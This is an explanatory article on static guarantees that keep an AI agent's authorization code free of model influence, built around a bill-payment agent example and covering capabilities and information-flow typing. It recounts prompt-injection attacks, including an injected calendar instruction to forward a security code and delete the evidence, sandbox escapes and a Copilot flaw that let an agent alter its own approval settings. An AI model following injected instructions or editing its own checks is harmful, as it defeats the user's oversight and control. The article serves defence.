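# Static guarantees that authorization code in AI agents is isolated from model output

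## What it means to isolate authorization code from a model

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns the model's text into actions, such as sending a message, editing a file or paying a bill. The agent's authorization logic is the code that decides which actions may run, together with the policy it applies and the records it reads. Isolating this logic from the model means building the program so that the model's output can affect a decision only through the request being decided. A static guarantee of isolation follows from the program's structure and holds for every text the model could produce, whereas a test covers only the texts someone tried.

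Three techniques that could supply such guarantees predate language models. Object-capability languages let a piece of code act only on things it holds a reference to. Taint tracking marks untrusted values and follows the marks as the program copies and combines them. Information-flow type systems reject a program before it runs if untrusted data could influence a trusted result.

### From text to action

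A language model takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, does everything else in an agent. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run for it. It then searches the reply for a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which the tool is SendMessageToChannel and the arguments are a team, a channel and a sentence to post there. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call.

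Tool results such as web pages and emails can contain instructions written by strangers. In a prompt injection, the text is addressed to the model, which may follow it as though the user had written it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and messaging tasks. The user asks how many appointments there are on 15 May, and the description of one calendar entry contains an instruction to forward a security code to an outside address and then delete the email that contained it. The small open model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the question without following the injected instruction. No injected instruction succeeded in any of the office tasks. With the same model and no defence, however, injected instructions succeeded in 19%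 of the banking cases and 58% of the cases set in the messaging service Slack.

Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could become part of a command. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues argue that this solution does not carry over to models, because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the separation must come from outside the model. Training lowers the success rate of attacks but does not bound it. They cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks: adaptive attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Writing the rules into the prompt has the same limitation. The current security guidance for the code editor VS Code reads: "Instructions guide the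 model; they aren't an enforcement boundary."

Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. Under this rule, designers treat all model output as untrusted, so they don't need to work out which outputs an attacker has influenced.

### The reference monitor and the trusted base

The standard design for checking untrusted programs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson's panel worried that a hostile user could "simply modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls". The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to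 data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can switch it off. The system must invoke it every time, and any code exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory check suspended, it and its supporting software totalled between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and penetration teams had repeatedly broken in.

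The panel also explained that such teams could not certify a system, because its security is still unknown after skilled attackers try and fail to break it. Tests of agent defences have shown the same problem. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, although most of the twelve had reported near-zero attack success against fixed collections of attacks. Those defences worked on or inside the model. A reference monitor for an agent sits between the model's tool calls and the tools, and its decision need not depend on whether an injection has manipulated the model.

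Any guarantee about a monitor depends on other parts of the system. Wagner, in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, defines the trusted computing base (here, the trusted base) as the portion of a system that must operate correctly for a security goal to hold. Anything outside it may misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating the goal. In his example of remote login, the trusted base includes the login program, the operating system, which could overwrite that program's memory, and the processor, which executes its instructions. It should not include a web browser on the same machine. A larger trusted base tends to contain more defects, and Wagner puts the industry's usual rate at one to five per thousand lines of code.

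An agent's trusted base should include the monitor but not the model. It also tends to include much of the harness. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, August 2026) presents a policy language for agents, with a monitor whose core has machine-checked proofs in the proof language Lean. *Agenra* still lists as trusted the Python code that translates policies, the code that carries messages to the core and dispatches approved calls, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

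Confidentiality limits where secret data may go, and integrity limits what untrusted data may influence. Microsoft gives an example of a confidentiality failure that needs no attacker. An agent answering a backlog of email reads one colleague's preview of the quarterly sales and passes the numbers to another colleague who asked for them but has no right to them. Isolating authorization logic is an integrity goal. The model must not change the list of approved payees or the remaining budget, but it may read the list, or work out the budget by submitting requests and noting which ones fail, without harming integrity.

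### A payment agent

The program below pays household bills. The policy is a fixed list of payees and a daily limit of 500, and the agent has already spent 300 today.

```
PAYEES = {"landlord", "power company", "water company"}  # policy
LIMIT  = 500                                             # policy
spent  = 300                                             # stored state

function authorize(r):                                   # r: the request
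    if r.payee not in PAYEES:       return REFUSE
    if r.amount <= 0:               return REFUSE
    if spent + r.amount > LIMIT:    return REFUSE
    return ALLOW

r = parse(model_output)            # payee "landlord", amount 250
if authorize(r) == ALLOW:
    spent = spent + r.amount
    pay(r.payee, r.amount)
```

The model outputs a request to pay the landlord 250. The landlord is on the list and the amount is positive, but 300 + 250 = 550, which exceeds 500, so the authorization code should reject the request. A request for 200 would pass because it would bring the total to exactly 500.

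### Why some model output must reach the check

A natural wish is that no model output should ever reach authorization logic. Taken literally, no useful agent can satisfy it. Write the decision as

d = f(p, s, r)

where p is the policy, s the stored state, r the request and f the function that applies the policy. In the example p is the payee list with the limit, s is the amount spent, and f is the body of `authorize`. The request r comes out of the model's text.

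Suppose the decision never varied with anything the model wrote. The model could write any two requests, r₁ and r₂, so f(p, s, r₁) would have to equal f(p, s, r₂). Under a given policy and state, the monitor would therefore give every request the same answer. It would have to permit both the rent payment and a payment to a stranger, or refuse both. Its answer could change only when the policy or state changed.

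If the model can choose only from a list of payments known to be acceptable, the monitor can approve anything on the list. The code that builds the list then makes the authorization decision, so it needs protection from the model too.

So some influence has to pass, and a useful guarantee must specify where. The stored state complicates this because the model's earlier calls can change later decisions, as they should under a spending limit. If the agent first pays the water company 100, `spent` rises to 400, and the monitor will refuse a later request for 150 that it would have allowed before.

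### Three properties

The weakest property worth proving is *policy integrity*. It means that model output cannot change the policy, the code that applies it, or the keys and approvals it relies on. In the formula, p and f stay fixed whatever the model writes. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues assume such a boundary around their monitor. Their agent may propose calls but may not change policy, register values or issue approvals.

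Policy integrity does not protect the state or the path to the check. Even if `PAYEES`, `LIMIT` and `authorize` are intact, a harness could give the check a false total, or skip the check when the model's text contains a certain phrase. *Request-only influence* excludes both. It requires policy integrity and also that the model affect decisions only through the requests it submits. More precisely, if two runs of the program start from the same policy and state, receive the same clock readings and human approvals, and the model submits the same requests at the same moments, then the decisions must be the same even if the rest of the model's output differs. This is a form of noninterference, the classical requirement that changing untrusted inputs not change trusted outputs, with an exception for the requests. The definition includes the clock because a daily limit resets at midnight, so the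 model can get a different decision by waiting.

The definition must also include policy integrity. Otherwise, a harness with a tool for editing its own settings would count as isolated, because the model would submit a request to raise the limit, the monitor would allow it, and the model would have influenced the authorization code only through requests.

Request-only influence doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. Without the line that rejects amounts of zero or less, a model's request to pay the landlord −100 would pass and lower `spent` to 200. The payment of 250 would then pass too, because it would bring the total to only 450. The day's limit would fail even though the model had acted only through its requests.

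*Argument integrity* also restricts the request itself. Chosen fields, such as the payee, must not come from untrusted sources unless an explicit step, called endorsement, relabels the value as trusted. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the landlord 200, but an injected email causes the model to name the power company instead. The power company is on the list and the amount is within the limit, so a monitor that fully satisfies request-only influence would still approve the payment. A rule that the payee must come from the user's own instruction would block it. Such a rule is effective only if the check itself is sound, so argument integrity is most useful when combined with the other two properties.

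To apply such a rule, the monitor needs information about where a value came from, which the text of a tool call does not contain. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a monitor with access only to tool inputs and outputs cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues work around this by having the agent refer to stored values by handle, a name for a result that the harness keeps. When the agent proposes to send a report to Alice, the monitor looks up the address behind the handle and compares it with the one that a designated directory lookup returned. This check relies on the directory, so if an attacker has compromised the directory, the monitor will approve the wrong address.

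Some tasks are incompatible with argument integrity. In an example from Narisetty and colleagues, the user tells the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The date and place have to come from the email, which is untrusted. Existing systems ask the user to endorse the action, but an attacker can deceive the user, and repeated prompts wear down the user's attention. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be secured.

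### Three routes into the check

Model output can corrupt the payment check by way of a copied value, a branch or a reference.

Copying is the easiest to see. Long conversations outgrow what a model can take in, so suppose the harness asks the model for a summary and afterwards reads the day's total back from it:

```
spent = read_number(model_summary)
```

If the summary gives the total as 100, the check computes 100 + 250 = 350 and allows the payment. Policy integrity still holds because the policy has not changed, but request-only influence fails. If the harness had read `LIMIT` from the summary, policy integrity would have failed too. In either case, the code copies a value from the model's text into the check by assignment, and a tool that tracks copies can find it.

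A branch can do the same damage without copying anything:

```
if "a new day has begun" in model_output:
    spent = 0
```

The model's output determines whether `spent` is set to zero, even though the zero is a constant the programmer wrote and no model output is copied into `spent`. After the assignment, the request for 250 passes. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Other implicit flows leave the state unchanged but control whether the check runs at all, for example when a harness skips `authorize` for any payment that the model has described as a refund. An analysis that tracks only copied values misses these flows.

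The last route exists when code that the model controls can reach the parts of the check. Many agents write small programs to do arithmetic or sort data, and some harnesses run those programs inside their own process. A program there with a reference to `PAYEES` can add a name to the list, and one that can reach `authorize` can replace it with a function that always returns `ALLOW`. Even without access to the list or the function, a program can defeat the check if it can change the request after the check and before the payment. Wagner describes the general flaw, called time-of-check to time-of-use, for files that change between when a program inspects them and when it opens them. Python makes references hard to contain. The boundary around the monitor in *Agenra* depends on the identity of Python objects within one process, and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues state that this "does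 not isolate arbitrary Python code".

A reference can be a pointer in memory, but it can also be the name of a settings file if the agent has a tool that can write to that file. In 2025, a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot let it change the settings that governed its own approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, and the official entry, CVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

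Vendors have since added checks to protect such files. The release notes for VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) describe a new confirmation step before an agent edits certain files, added because an agent might damage configuration files accidentally or maliciously. The editor's current guidance warns that this step is not guaranteed to stop changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it. The confirmation step therefore falls short of a reference monitor, because it does not meet Anderson's second requirement, that the check run every time.

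## Object-capability languages, 1966 to 2010

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants its use. If code can act only on things it holds capabilities for, a program written by a model cannot change the list of approved payees unless other code has given it a way to reach the list. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) traces the idea to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who in 1966 published a design for computers that many users share. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities and refers to a block of memory by the position of the block's capability in the list, so it cannot name a block it has no capability for.

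### The confused deputy

Most operating systems keep names and permissions separate. A program can name any file, and the system then checks whether the program or its user may open it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this arrangement failed at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

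The compiler was running with both its own licence, which was meant for the statistics, and the user's permissions, which were meant for the debugging output. A file name does not indicate which permission should apply, and the system accepted the request because the licence covered it. Checking names inside the compiler would have been a poor fix, because some users had legitimate reasons to send output to SYSX and the programmers would have had to update the check whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose between its two permissions. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

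With capabilities, the compiler would start with a reference to STAT, and the user would pass the compiler a reference to the output file. A user without access to BILL would have no reference to pass. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this property "no designation without authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They argue that access control lists, which record beside each resource who may use it, cannot provide this property. Under such lists, programs must refer to resources by names that carry no permission.

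An agent's harness can have the same flaw as the compiler. Suppose one of its tools takes a file name from the model and opens the file with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. If the model outputs the name of the harness's own settings file, the tool will open it. The tool has ambient authority, which is power that code has just by running, without having received a reference. The harness could remove this authority by giving the tool a capability for the project directory alone and keeping the settings outside that directory.

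### How references spread

Object-capability languages apply the same idea inside a program. An object combines some data with the functions that can read or change it, and a reference to the object is the capability to call those functions. Miller, whose thesis uses a language called E, lists every way an object B can come to hold a reference to an object C:

- B already holds the reference when the program starts.
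- B creates C.
- B's creator already holds a reference to C and supplies it when creating B.
- Another object holds references to both B and C, and passes C to B in a call.

Miller summarizes the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no references between them and no third object can reach both, they stay separate whatever their code does.

A reviewer can use these rules to bound what a piece of code can affect. The reviewer draws a point for each object and an arrow for each reference, then follows every arrow from the variables the code can use. The code cannot reach anything outside the resulting set until an object with access to both sides passes a reference across. The seL4 kernel applies similar rules to separate processes. Capture checking, a newer feature of Scala, records in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach.

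The payment agent can use these rules if its check is rewritten to receive everything it needs:

```
function authorize(policy, spent, r):
    if r.payee not in policy.payees:       return REFUSE
    if r.amount <= 0:                      return REFUSE
    if spent + r.amount > policy.limit:    return REFUSE
    return ALLOW

function make_submit(policy, spent, pay):
    function submit(r):
        if authorize(policy, spent, r) == ALLOW:
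            spent = spent + r.amount
            pay(r.payee, r.amount)
    return submit
```

The harness calls `make_submit` once, with the policy, the day's total of 300 and `pay`, the function that moves money. It gives model-written programs only `submit`, so they have no reference to `pay` and cannot skip the check.

Following the arrows overstates the program's access in this case. `submit` holds references to the policy, the total and `pay`, so all three are reachable from a program that holds `submit`. A reviewer has to read `submit` to see that it never passes those references on. Miller therefore distinguishes permission, which covers what code can use directly, from authority, which also covers effects it can cause through other code. The program has permission to call `submit` and authority to make the payments that `submit` approves.

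Such wrappers can also revoke access. Miller describes a *caretaker*, an object that forwards calls to another object until its owner switches it off. A harness could put a caretaker in front of `submit` and switch the caretaker off when the user stops the agent.

### What the language must forbid

The graph is reliable only if code cannot act outside it. In C++ a program can turn an integer into a pointer and so forge a reference to any object. Python does not allow this in ordinary code, but a program holding `submit` can read `pay` out of the function's `__closure__` attribute. Java protects its pointers but has other features that make the graph unreliable.

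*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) removes those features from Java, leaving a subset that is an object-capability language. E relies on checks while a program runs, but Joe-E's guarantees are static because a verifier examines each source file beforehand and rejects any that breaks the rules. The table lists the main restrictions and the damage each restricted feature could do in the payment agent.

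| Java feature | What it could allow | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Global variables that can change | Any code could add a payee to a global list | Global values must be immutable, including everything they refer to |
| Reflection, which can ignore the `private` marking | A caller could extract `pay` from an object that hides it | Joe-E code cannot use this facility |
| Native methods, written in another language | Code could alter any memory in the process | Joe-E code cannot define them |
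| Library functions that open a file by name | Any code could rewrite a policy file | Code must receive an object for the file or its directory |
| Exceptions that carry objects | A failure inside `pay` could carry a private reference to the caller | Exceptions must be immutable |
| Catching errors such as running out of memory | A caller could exhaust memory during an update, then exploit the half-changed state | Joe-E code cannot run after such an error |

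The rule about files requires someone to review Java's standard library and decide which functions are safe, which Mettler and colleagues call taming. Java's `File` object has a method that returns the parent directory, so code holding a single file could move up to the root directory and reach everything on the disk. Another function opens a named file inside a given directory, but if the directory is missing, it treats the name as a path from the root. Joe-E blocks the first and puts a check around the second. An earlier security review of E's tamed library had found that its developers had allowed several unsafe methods by mistake. Mettler and colleagues call the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness in our approach".

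Web companies had a similar problem because they wanted to run strangers' JavaScript inside their own pages, much as some harnesses run model-written programs inside their own process. Yahoo's ADsafe and Facebook's FBJS restricted the language for this purpose. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly found ways for scripts to escape both restricted languages.

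An ADsafe library function blocked the creation of "script" page elements, which would let an advertisement run unrestricted code. The function converted its argument to text twice, once to check it and again to use it. Maffeis and colleagues passed it an object that produced "div" the first time and "script" the second. A payment request could likewise return "landlord" when `authorize` reads the payee and a stranger's name when `pay` reads it. Requests therefore need to be plain, immutable data.

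The FBJS flaw came from shared state that scripts could change. Every application on a Facebook page could reach the same built-in JavaScript functions and alter their properties. Two applications could use those properties to exchange messages, and a malicious application could break the sandbox entirely by replacing a function that Facebook's own code called. Both companies were told of the flaws, and ADsafe's developer fixed them promptly.

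Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) designed Google's Caja to make third-party scripts safe in web applications. It used an object-capability subset of JavaScript called Cajita. A Cajita module has no access to global variables and receives everything from the page that loads it. It reads and writes object properties only through two functions that check each access. Google has since archived Caja, but the retrospective *Google Caja* reports that the work continues as Secure ECMAScript and Hardened JavaScript.

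### A proof of isolation

Maffeis and colleagues also proved when such restrictions are sufficient. They treat memory as a set of locations and record every read or write of a location as an action. For a program t starting with memory H, auth(H, t) is a set containing every action t could perform on the locations already in H. The set may also include actions that t never performs.

A language is *authority safe* if it meets two conditions. Running a program t can change the authority of another program u only if t writes to a location that u has authority to read. When that happens, u can gain at most the authority t has, plus access to newly created locations.

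Now suppose several programs run one after another in such a language, and let F be a set of forbidden actions. The theorem guarantees that none of them performs an action in F or writes anything that a later one reads, provided two conditions hold at the start:

- auth(H, t) ∩ F = ∅ for every program t, so that none has authority to perform a forbidden action.
- No program has authority to write a location that a later program has authority to read.

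In a capability-safe language, a program's authority comes from the references it contains, and running other code can extend that authority only within similar limits. Maffeis and colleagues then prove that every capability-safe language is authority safe and that the core of Cajita is capability safe.

In the payment agent, F would contain every write to the policy, to the day's total and to the code of `authorize`. Suppose the model writes a program to add up some bills. The harness runs it in Cajita with a reference only to a list of amounts, then uses the result in a payment request. If no forbidden location is reachable from the list, the program cannot change the policy, the total or `authorize`, whatever the model wrote. If the harness runs several such programs, it must also give each program data that earlier ones could not have changed.

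This result does not cover a program that holds `submit`, because calling `submit` can change the total, and that write is in F. Someone has to show separately that `submit` makes the change only after `authorize` has approved the request. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) later studied how to formally verify wrappers like this in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*.

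The proof assumes that programs run in sequence, whereas an agent may run several tools at once. It covers Cajita's design, not Google's implementation, and assumes that the two functions controlling property access behave as specified. A mistake in either function would break the guarantee, even though the theorem would still be true.

### Authorization as a pure function

Isolating model-written programs protects the authorization check from interference. Work on pure functions, whose results depend only on their arguments and which change nothing else, offers a guarantee about the check itself. *Verifiable functional purity in Java* (Finifter, Mettler, Sastry and Wagner, 2008) examined how to verify that Java methods are pure. Mettler and colleagues report that the team extended an object-capability language to make it deterministic and converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines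 to Joe-E. The converted parser always gives the same output for the same input and has no side effects.

The argument for purity follows from the rules on references. A Joe-E method can reach only its arguments, the object it belongs to, global values and whatever it creates. Global values are immutable. If the arguments and the method's own object are immutable too, the method cannot store information between calls or change anything outside itself. The language must also block access to the clock and other sources of varying results, so that equal arguments always give equal results.

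Mettler and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an image decoder downloaded from an untrusted source. A malicious image that exploits a bug in the decoder can affect only the picture decoded from it. It cannot alter later pictures or send anything over the network. Similarly, a malformed payment request could at worst produce a wrong answer to that request.

Suppose `authorize` is pure and receives only immutable values. Let p be the policy, sₖ the day's total before request number k, and rₖ the request. The decision dₖ and the next total are then

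dₖ = f(p, sₖ, rₖ)

sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, rₖ, dₖ)

where f is `authorize` and g adds the amount if the decision was to allow the payment. Take two runs with the same policy, starting total and requests, in which the rest of the model's output differs. The first decision is the same in both runs, because f receives the same arguments. The total after it is therefore the same too, so the second decision must match, and so on for every later request. This is request-only influence. If the policy depends on the time or on a human's approval, the harness passes that in as another argument, since a pure function cannot look it up.

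The proof depends on g as well as f, so a reviewer must check where the total comes from. `authorize` would still be pure if the harness took the total from the model's summary, or reset it when the model's output indicated a new day. Keeping the total inside `submit` makes both mistakes harder to make, because no other code can assign to it. But the harness could still call `make_submit` again with a total of zero, so the reviewer has to find all code that holds a reference to `pay` and confirm that it checks requests against the true total. Joe-E makes this search practical, since code without a path to `pay` needs no review.

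A pure function can also enforce the wrong rule. Mettler and colleagues give the example of an online game whose players transfer money between purses. The transfer function rejects negative amounts and any transfer that would make the new balance negative. The second test is needed because Java's 64-bit integers wrap around when they grow too large. The `authorize` function above has no such test. If it used these integers, a request to pay the landlord 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 would bring the total to a large negative number, which is below the limit of 500, so the function would approve the payment every time.

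Joe-E does not limit how much time or memory code uses, so a request might make the check run indefinitely or crash. The harness should treat a missing answer as a refusal. The reviewer must also trust the verifier, the tamed library, Java itself and any ordinary Java code in the same process, which Joe-E does not restrict. Waterken, a server that Mettler and colleagues use to host mutually untrusted web applications, has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java.

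### The right function with the wrong payee

Even a fully protected check does not provide argument integrity. The model is allowed to call `submit`, so if an injected email leads it to name the power company instead of the landlord, the payment still goes through. Capabilities restrict which code may call `submit`, but not where the values in a call come from.

More specific capabilities can prevent some of these errors. The harness could take the payee from the user's instruction and give the model a function that pays only the landlord. The model could not then use that function to pay the power company, though an injected email could still affect the amount. This works only if the harness can identify the payee without the model's help. If the user says "pay the bill in my inbox", some code has to turn a name in an email into a capability, and the reference graph does not record that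 the name came from a stranger. Miller's model treats names and numbers as data that any code may use if it can learn or guess them. Mettler and colleagues therefore recommend capabilities for controlling a program's side effects, and information-flow techniques for policies on how data moves through a system.

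## From labelled data to type systems that prove non-influence, 1976 to 1999

Unlike capabilities, information-flow control (IFC) tracks where values such as the payee's name came from. It labels each value by how trusted or secret it is and blocks the flows that the labels forbid. Between 1976 and 1999, IFC developed from a set of rules about labels into type systems that check a whole program before it runs. For one small language, researchers proved that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results in any program that passes the type check.

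### Labels and their order

When Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), operating systems could stop a program from opening a file, but most did not control where the contents went after a permitted read. The paper's model addresses this gap in access control by labelling every object, from whole files to single variables, and defining the permitted flows between labels. In the model, A ≤ B means that information labelled A may flow into an object labelled B.

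The payment agent needs only two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Information may flow from T to U but not from U to T. The harness may copy the day's total into an untrusted log, but may not copy the model's text into the total. Although the order can look backwards, T is the lower label because trusted data may go anywhere.

When a program computes with two values, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, T ⊔ T is T, and any join that includes U is U. Adding an untrusted 250 to a trusted 300 gives an untrusted 550.

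Denning argued that any sensible set of labels forms a lattice, an order in which every two labels have a lowest label above both. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, a rule against copying a straight to c would achieve nothing, so the rules must allow that flow too. Likewise, a program that may copy a to c and b to c separately can also combine them there, so the label of the combination must be allowed to flow to c. With these properties, checking takes little computation, because a checker can examine each statement separately and compare one joined label with the destination's label instead of comparing every input's.

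Larger lattices can track several properties at once. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses four labels, marking values in agent programs as untrusted, secret, both or neither.

### Trust levels for whole programs

Denning's two-label example concerned secrecy. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), K. J. Biba applied ordered labels to trust. One of his examples is a military database of transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy label cannot express both requirements. The payment agent's list of payees is similar, since the model may read it but must not edit it.

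Biba gave every program and every object an integrity level, il, which rises with trust. Under his strict policy, a program s is subject to three rules:

- s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- s may call another program s′ only if il(s′) ≤ il(s).

A program s that carries information from o₁ to o₂ must read o₁ and modify o₂. The rules require il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁), so the information moves to an equal or lower integrity level. Because this holds at every step, no chain of programs can carry information to a higher level than it started at. Biba noted that this protection depends on someone having assigned the levels properly.

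These rules are too coarse for the payment agent because they treat the harness as one program. The harness needs a high level to update `spent`, but at that level it is not allowed to read anything the model writes, including the requests.

Biba also described two looser policies. The low-water mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers its level to that of the least trusted object it has read. After reading one message from the model, the harness could no longer update the total unless someone restarted it. The ring policy lets a program read anything and keep its level, and relies on the program to validate what it reads. This would stop the model from writing to the authorization policy directly, but not stop a harness from copying a false total out of the model's summary, so a useful guarantee has to follow labels through the harness's own code.

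### Following labels through code

Denning distinguished explicit flows, such as a copied value, from implicit flows, such as the faulty daily reset in the opening section. An implicit flow occurs even when the program skips the statement inside the branch. For example, if b starts at 1 and is still 1 after `if a = 0 then b := 0` runs, then a was not zero.

A checker can catch such flows by keeping a program-counter label, or pc, the join of the labels of all the conditions that led to the current statement. Denning credits the idea to J. S. Fenton, who designed an abstract computer that raised this label on entering a branch and restored it on leaving. Every assignment inside the branch is then checked against the condition's label as well as the copied value's.

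Denning proposed that a compiler do these checks, so that they add no overhead at run time and a program that fails them never starts. But early checkers of this kind rested on informal arguments. Proving one correct required a precise definition of what it means for one thing not to influence another.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the definition. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Their test is to delete the first group's commands and look for a difference. Let w be any sequence of commands by any users, let wᵤ be what user u sees after it, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

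wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

The "users" can be processes, and the definition can be limited to certain commands. In one of their examples, commands that change permissions may have an effect only when a designated security officer uses them. This is close to policy integrity if the model is treated as one of the other users, whose attempts to change permissions must have no effect.

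For a program that starts with some inputs and finishes with some results, it is easier to compare two runs that differ only in their untrusted input. Let t be the trusted inputs, let u and u′ be any two untrusted inputs, and let P_T(t, u) be the trusted results of program P. Noninterference requires

P_T(t, u) = P_T(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

A single run can never show that a program has this property, because the property compares two runs.

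### The typing rules

In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine turned Denning's checks into a type system. It rejects a program that contains a forbidden flow, much as an ordinary type system might reject one that adds a number to a word. Their examples concern secrecy, but the rules use only the order of the labels, so they apply equally well to trust.

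Every variable has a fixed label. The label of an expression is the join of the labels of the variables in it, and a constant such as 0 has the lowest label, T. Checking starts with the program-counter label, pc, set to T. The table gives the rules in terms of pc.

| Statement | The checker accepts it under pc if |
|---|---|
| x := e | label(e) ⊔ pc ≤ label(x) |
| c₁; c₂ | it accepts both c₁ and c₂ under pc |
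| if e then c₁ else c₂ | it accepts both c₁ and c₂ under pc ⊔ label(e) |
| while e do c | it accepts c under pc ⊔ label(e) |

Volpano and colleagues have no separate pc. They give each command a type, written τ cmd, which guarantees that the command assigns only to variables labelled τ or higher. A U cmd therefore changes no trusted variable. Their rule for conditionals, with its requirements above the line, is

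```
e : τ      c₁ : τ cmd      c₂ : τ cmd
-------------------------------------
   if e then c₁ else c₂ : τ cmd
```

The checker may treat a trusted expression as untrusted and a U cmd as a T cmd, but neither conversion works in reverse. For these four kinds of statement, both versions of the rules accept the same programs.

The loop rule matters because a loop can copy a number without ever assigning it. This one counts up to the length of the model's text:

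```
n := 0;
while n < length(text) do n := n + 1
```

The condition reads `text`, so pc inside the loop is U, and the checker accepts the program only if `n` has the label U.

### Two versions of the payment check

The small language has no functions, so the payment check becomes a sequence of statements that stores the result in a variable, `allowed`. An `if` without an `else` does nothing when its condition is false.

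```
allowed := 0;
if payee in PAYEES then
    if 0 < amount then
        if spent + amount <= LIMIT then
            allowed := 1;
            spent := spent + amount
```

The request's fields, `payee` and `amount`, come from the model. If both had the label U, the conditions would raise pc to U and the checker would reject every assignment to a trusted `allowed`. But a useful decision has to depend on the request, as the opening section showed. The programmer therefore labels the request T and the rest of the model's output, `text`, U, to test whether the request is the only part of that output that influences the decision. Here T means only that a value may influence the decision, not that anyone believes it. `PAYEES`, `LIMIT`, `spent` and `allowed` also have the label T.

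The derivation is short:

- `allowed := 0` assigns a constant under pc = T. The rule needs T ⊔ T ≤ T, which holds.
- The three conditions read only `payee`, `PAYEES`, `amount`, `spent` and `LIMIT`. Each has the label T, so pc remains T inside all three branches.
- `allowed := 1` and `spent := spent + amount` both need T ⊔ T ≤ T, which holds.

The checker accepts the program. Now put the faulty daily reset from the opening section in front of it:

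```
if "a new day has begun" in text then
    spent := 0;
```

The condition reads `text`, so pc inside the branch is T ⊔ U = U. The assignment `spent := 0` then requires T ⊔ U ≤ T, which simplifies to U ≤ T and is false. The checker therefore rejects the program, even though the assigned value is a constant.

Running the rejected program twice with different text shows the interference. Both runs start with `spent` at 300 and a request to pay the landlord 250. If the text contains the phrase, the program resets the total, allows the payment and finishes with `spent` at 250. With any other text, the program refuses the payment and `spent` stays at 300.

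Two labels are not enough for the payment agent. With the request labelled T, the checker would also accept `LIMIT := amount`, which lets the model raise its own limit through a request. Adding a third label, R for "request", between the other two prevents this, so that T ≤ R ≤ U. The policy keeps the label T, the text keeps U, and `payee`, `amount`, `spent` and `allowed` take R. The checker still accepts the payment check and rejects the reset, but it now also rejects `LIMIT := amount`, because R may not flow to T. The soundness theorem applies at every level, so it guarantees at level T that neither requests nor text can change the policy's values, and at level R that text cannot change the decision or the total.

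The same method can express argument integrity. If the programmer gives `payee` the label T, the checker rejects any code that fills it from the model's text. The harness must obtain the payee from the user's instruction or relabel the model's choice through endorsement.

### Why accepted programs do not interfere

The soundness theorem applies when a program that the rules accept is run from two memories that agree on every variable labelled τ or lower. If both runs finish, the final memories also agree on those variables. With τ = T, this is the two-run formula above.

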